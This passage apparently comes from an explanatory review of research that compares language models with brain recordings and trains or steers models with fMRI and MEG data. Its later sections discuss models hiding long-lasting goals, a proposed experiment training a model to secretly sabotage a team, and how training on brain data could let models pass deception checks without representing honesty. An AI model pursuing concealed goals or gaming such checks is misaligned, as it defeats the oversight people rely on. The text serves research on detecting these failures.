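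*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that models represent their own beliefs and those of others. If so, researchers could test whether these representations are as separate in a model as they seem to be in the brain. Researchers would still have to distinguish the model's own beliefs from those of a character it is playing.

In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, the psychologist Rachel Metzgar asks a related question, whether people and models represent their conversation partner as having a mind. In her study, 23 people each had 40 spoken conversations in a scanner. The partner was always an AI system, but it was labelled as human in half of the conversations. In a parallel experiment, copies of LLaMA-2-13B talked to partners labelled as human or AI.

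Probes of the model's activations identified whether its partner was labelled human or AI with up to 79.5% accuracy, compared with 55% for a control in which "a human" or "an AI" was only a code word. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed how the model wrote. But in one example, steering it towards "human" filled its answer with giggles and other informal asides, so the direction may partly represent a casual style. The models used more phrases about mental states with partners labelled human, while people used more with partners labelled AI. As in the study of false beliefs, the experiments on people and models ran in parallel, without a direct comparison between brain activity and activations.

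### Goals that last and goals that people hide

None of these tasks involves a long-lasting goal. The volunteers who planned to add or subtract had to remember their choice only until the numbers appeared, and the video game levels lasted a minute. Someone who plans to change careers may keep that goal for years but spend most of each day not thinking about it. A scan during lunch might contain no trace of it, because the brain can store a goal in the connections between neurons without keeping it active. Similarly, training could give a model a tendency to pursue some outcome, and that tendency might affect the model's activations only when an opportunity arises. Probing the model on ordinary questions could then miss the goal.

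The tasks don't involve concealed goals either. The volunteers in the study by Haynes and colleagues kept their choice private, but they gained nothing by hiding it and didn't have to pretend to want something else. People who hide a goal usually have to act as if they had a different one, and often have to lie about it.

A better experiment could use a cooperative game that lasts several weeks. Some players would secretly earn more if the team failed, and would have to avoid suspicion. Others would know about this payment but have no chance of receiving it, so researchers could distinguish having the goal from knowing about it. Researchers would also need a group keeping an unrelated secret, since secrecy itself may affect brain activity.

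A matching experiment on a model would be harder to set up. If researchers told the model to sabotage the team, it might only be following an instruction or playing a character. They could instead train it to favour the team's failure without mentioning this in the prompt, then test whether it found new ways to cause failure when the other players blocked its first attempt.

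## Training models on brain data

A model's activations could predict activity in a brain region even if they hardly affect the model's output, so brain-model similarity doesn't show whether the model uses the information it shares with the brain. Researchers can investigate this by training a model to become more or less similar to the brain and testing what else changes.

Researchers can also teach a model a new skill and then measure its similarity to brain activity. Aw and Toneva did this with four language models in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022). All four became better at predicting brain activity, although three didn't improve at ordinary language modelling. Other results are mixed. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports a benefit from specialisation, but also cites a study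 in which fine-tuning on ten language tasks mostly failed to raise similarity. In these experiments, similarity might just be a by-product of the skill, so researchers have to change the similarity itself to find out whether it contributes to anything.

### The training objective and its controls

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. To train on brain data, researchers add a second term to the usual loss:

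$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{brain}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model does its task, such as predicting the next word. The second measures how badly the model's activations predict the brain activity of people who read or heard the same text. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If it is too low, the recordings have little effect on training, and if it is too high, the model may lose some of its ability to use language.

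A model may improve after training on brain recordings only because it has had more practice with the text. The standard control is an identical model trained on recordings shuffled so that the scans no longer match the words. Shuffling whole blocks of scans is better than shuffling single scans because it preserves the slow drift within each block. Researchers can also train the control model on recordings from a brain region that shouldn't matter for the ability being tested, or on activations from another AI model.

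Researchers who train models on brain data also need to check that the model uses the recordings. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to decode stories by giving fMRI data to Llama 3.2 1B as input. The model largely bypassed the brain signal and relied on its ability to predict text. The paper calls for blind controls, which would measure how well such a system does without useful brain data.

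### From BERT to speech models

In an early use of this approach, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a text model, on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of a book.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, extended training on brain data to three speech models. They fine-tuned each model separately on brain recordings from eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. The models' similarity to activity in the higher language regions rose by about 30% for two of them but did not rise significantly for the third. Fine-tuning on shuffled blocks of scans lowered the similarity. After brain-tuning, simple features of sound also accounted for less of the similarity in all three models.

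The brain-tuned models did better at recognising words and speech sounds and at transcribing speech. Emotion recognition was the exception, improving slightly in one model and getting slightly worse in the other two. The two tasks with the largest gains also improved when Moussa and colleagues used activations from text models instead of brain data. The recordings may therefore have supplied information about language that text models had but these speech models lacked.

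Cheng and colleagues, who linked brain scores to abstraction, also fine-tuned models to predict brain activity. The fine-tuning raised the intrinsic dimension of the models' activations and the amount of information about meaning in them. This result is better evidence for their explanation than a correlation across layers, but it still concerns meaning in general rather than deception, goals or values.

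### Models trained to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva did the opposite of brain-tuning by training language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. They call these models "brain-misaligned", a term unrelated to AI alignment.

The study used three language models (BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B) and two sets of fMRI recordings. In the first, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, which gave 1,211 scans per person. In the second, six people read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, which gave 4,028 scans per person. In language regions, the researchers used voxels with an estimated noise ceiling above 0.05.

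They attached a small output layer to each model and trained it to predict the voxels as well as it could. Its loss was

$$L_{\text{brain}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} r_v^2$$

where $V$ is the number of voxels and $r_v$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in voxel $v$. During training, a gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of the correction before it reached the rest of the model. The output layer therefore kept learning to find brain-related information, while the model learned to remove whatever the output layer had found. The square matters because a prediction that is exactly upside down ($r = -1$) contains as much information as a perfect one. Without it, the model could have reduced its score by reversing the information instead of removing it.

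The control models had the same training, including the gradient reversal, but with shuffled scans. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if the main model predicted brain activity significantly worse than its control and the two didn't differ significantly in language modelling performance. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

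The researchers then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. One task is to tell "the cucumber was hurled" from "the cucumber were hurled". A model won on a dataset only if it did significantly better than its counterpart, so the results show how often each model was better but not by how much.

Overall, the control models won significantly more often. The table lists the areas in which the difference was significant for each combination of model and recordings:

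| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Moth Radio Hour* |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Meaning, grammar, word forms, reasoning, text structure | Meaning, grammar |
| GPT-2 small | None | None |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meaning, grammar | Grammar, word forms |

For GPT-2 and *Harry Potter*, even the overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). With the *Moth* stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent, perhaps because the training had removed less of its similarity to the brain. When the researchers averaged over all six combinations, the control models won more often in every area, but the difference was not significant in any single area. There is therefore fairly good evidence for an overall decline, but weaker evidence that particular abilities suffered most.

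Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. That seems too strong, because they measured competence with probes. The probes showed that information about language had become harder to read from the models' activations, not that the models could no longer use language. The models still predicted words about as well as the controls did, so at least for that task, they seem not to have needed some of the information they shared with the brain.

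The shuffled control also doesn't rule out that losing information about the text may have harmed the main model, whether or not that information had anything special to do with the brain. Shuffled scans have no stable relationship to the text, so a model trained to remove information about them has little to remove, while the main model had to remove real information about the text. Sentence length, for example, helps to predict brain activity and is also one of the grammar tasks in the benchmark. To separate these explanations, researchers could train another model to remove an equally rich description of the text that doesn't come from the brain.

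The study also included brain-tuned models, which beat the shuffled controls in all six combinations. However, only the controls had been trained with gradient reversal, so the two groups differed in more than the shuffling. The brain-tuned models beat the original models in most combinations.

### Guiding deductive reasoning with fMRI

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used brain data to improve a more specific ability, logical reasoning. The team, from Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, used existing scans of ten people who had solved 70 logic problems. In one type of problem, participants were told that all blons are pink and that Ken is a blon, and had to judge whether Ken is pink. Nonsense words like "blon" made it harder to answer from general knowledge. In the other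 type, participants compared people's height, speed or age.

The volunteers judged 86.4% of the conclusions correctly. Ten language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, ranged from 71.4% to 97.1%.

Xiao and colleagues first measured similarity with an encoding model, using voxels from regions that earlier studies had linked to deduction. The average score was about 76% of the noise ceiling across all the problems, but only about 27% within each type of problem. They describe these figures as shares of the explainable variance, but they calculated them by dividing one correlation by another. The corresponding shares of variance would be about 58% and 7%.

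Most of the higher score came from the difference between the two types of problem. People tended to take longer over one type, and the researchers processed the scans for the two types separately. Either could have added to that difference, so the within-type score is better evidence about reasoning. It was well above the score for untrained models, but most of the explainable activity remained unexplained.

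**Changing an answer.** The researchers next tried to correct the models' mistakes. For each volunteer, they fitted weights $W$ that predict brain activity from a model's activations $x$. When a model got a problem wrong and the volunteer had got it right, they calculated how to change $x$ so that the prediction would look more like the volunteer's recorded activity $y$:

$$g = \nabla_x S(Wx, y)$$

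Here $S$ is a measure of similarity, and $g$ is the direction in which a small change to the activations increases $S$ fastest. They moved the activations in this direction in small steps, within a set limit, and stopped as soon as the answer was correct.

With a large enough limit, the method corrected every mistake in the six models tested. This was an easy test, because the only possible answers were "true" and "false", so any change to a wrong answer made it right, and a correction counted if any one of the ten volunteers' recordings produced it. The comparison with the controls is more informative. Real recordings changed answers with smaller adjustments than random signals or random directions did, and recordings from the reasoning regions worked better than those from language regions or from areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

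Xiao and colleagues then averaged the successful directions and applied the average to new problems. This is a harder test, because a direction that only reversed answers would also make the model's correct answers wrong. Accuracy improved in four of the six models.

**Fine-tuning.** In the main training experiment, the models learned from the correct answers and the brain recordings together:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} - \lambda \sum S(Wx, y)$$

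The second term covered the problems a model had initially got wrong, and used recordings only from volunteers who had answered them correctly. Compared with training on the answers alone, it raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points. The abstract's figure of "up to 13%" is the difference between one model's best of five runs with brain data (83.7%) and its best of five without (70.5%), on a different type of logic problem.

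The gain was small but appeared in all ten models, and the method also helped with a second dataset, in which people had compared pairs of pictures. The recordings' contribution is less clear. The volunteers pressed one button for "true" and another for "false", and the brain regions included the precentral gyrus, which contains the main motor area. The scans could have carried information about the correct answer or about which finger pressed the button. Training a model's middle layers to match the scans might then have much the same effect as giving those layers the correct answer.

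Xiao and colleagues report that brain recordings worked better than targets built from the answer labels, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Researchers could test it more directly by swapping the buttons halfway through the experiment and leaving out the motor areas.

### Steering with directions from brain recordings

Brain data can also supply a direction for steering a model without retraining it. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, used MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories. He measured how closely slow rhythms in different sensors were synchronized, then fitted a regression that predicted these patterns from each word's frequency, its part of speech and how much it changed GPT's representation of the text. He averaged the predictions for each word to get its brain pattern.

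Andric then used a statistical method to split these patterns into 20 axes, and labelled each axis by checking which properties of words it varied with. He fitted a regression to predict the axes from the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model. He used the regression weights for one axis as a direction to add to the activations while the model generated text.

The strongest results were for an axis related to word frequency. The table shows how far different directions shifted the frequency of the words TinyLlama used, in standard deviations:

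| Direction added to layer 11 | Shift towards commoner words |
|---|---|
| Brain-derived axis | 0.92 |
| Average difference between common and rare words in TinyLlama | 1.67 |
| Probe for word frequency, trained on text alone | −0.30 |
| Random direction | −0.02 |

Steering changed the property named in the axis's label, but word frequency had been one of the three inputs to the brain patterns. When Andric left word frequency out, the closest new axis correlated with the original at only 0.19. He therefore treats this axis as supervised and doesn't claim that it emerged from the recordings. Steering also had no effect in GPT-2, and its effect reversed sign at an earlier layer of TinyLlama.

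An axis that separated living from non-living things is more relevant to finding concepts, because the distinction was not one of the inputs. The separation remained after Andric controlled for word frequency, length and predictability. Steering along the axis increased the share of words for living things, but only by 0.17 standard deviations.

The brain-derived direction for word frequency was almost perpendicular to the one Andric calculated from TinyLlama's own activations, yet steering with either one made the model use more common words. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for a property. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem formally and includes truthfulness among its examples of properties researchers might want to steer. Even if a brain-derived direction made a model more honest, the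 model might normally use a different direction to represent honesty.

*EmoMind* (2026) comes closer to steering a chosen psychological property, in this case emotion. The system decodes 34 emotion scores from a person's fMRI scan and uses them to rewrite a neutral description of what the person saw. On two datasets, it did better than GPT-4, which was given only the names of the five strongest decoded emotions. The scores are used to control which emotions the system expresses, so the method doesn't test whether a language model already represents those emotions as people do.

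No published study appears to have used a brain-derived direction to steer a language model's honesty, goals or moral values.

### General ability or a particular concept

These experiments show that brain recordings can contain information useful to a model, but not that this information concerns the concepts that matter most for AI safety. Merlin and Toneva removed everything their output layer could find in language regions, which probably included much simpler information than beliefs or intentions. Their benchmark had no tests of deception. The reasoning study is more specific, but a better representation of logic could help a model deceive people as well as assist them.

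Karpov and colleagues trained models on brain scans of people making moral judgments, but this didn't reliably raise the models' similarity to brain activity or their accuracy. Even a successful attempt could be misinterpreted. Fine-tuning Centaur on human choices also made it better at predicting brain activity, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that treating this as evidence of a shared cognitive process is reverse inference.

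A test of deception would have to change only the part of a model's similarity to the brain that relates to deception. Researchers could train one model to predict badly a brain pattern that distinguishes lies from equally selfish choices, and a second model to predict badly a pattern related to selfishness. If only the first model lost the ability to recognise or tell lies, the information it had shared with the brain probably contributed to that ability. But the best pattern available, from Lee and colleagues, is barely better than chance on single rounds, so a model trained on it would mostly be learning from noise.

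### Whether the brain remains an independent check

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes fine-tuning models on brain data, among other approaches. Merlin and Toneva cite it for the idea that models more similar to the brain may be safer and more trustworthy.

One argument for training on brain data is that it could guide how a model reaches an answer. Two models can give the same honest answer for different reasons. For example, one may be reporting what it believes, while the other has learned that this answer earns approval. Training on answers alone rewards both equally. If recordings could distinguish the two processes, researchers could reward only the first. Xiao and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning, and propose theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, as a possible next target.

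A model that better understands what its users believe could explain things to them more clearly, but it could also mislead them more effectively. Training data is also scarce. A few thousand scans from one person are enough to adjust a small model's representation of language, but they may contain no examples of that person lying for gain.

Training models on brain data also makes that data less useful for checking them. A high similarity score is evidence that a model represents deception as people do only if models that represent it differently are less likely to score high. If researchers train models for high scores until 95% of both kinds achieve them, a high score provides no evidence of how a model represents deception.

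Testing on new people and new stories would show that the model hadn't just memorised the recordings, but not that it had learned to represent deception. The original lie detector built by Lee and colleagues worked on people who weren't in its training data, even though it also responded to selfishness. A model trained to match that detector's output could learn to represent selfishness, and would then pass a test on any new volunteer who lied for money.

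The final test therefore has to separate things that went together in training. Researchers could train on recordings of ordinary stories and reserve recordings of other stories for testing, including stories about honest mistakes, kind lies and selfish choices that deceive nobody. They would have to keep the reserved recordings out of every training decision, including which layer to use and when to stop. If they retrained the model each time it failed the test, the reserved recordings would gradually become training data too.
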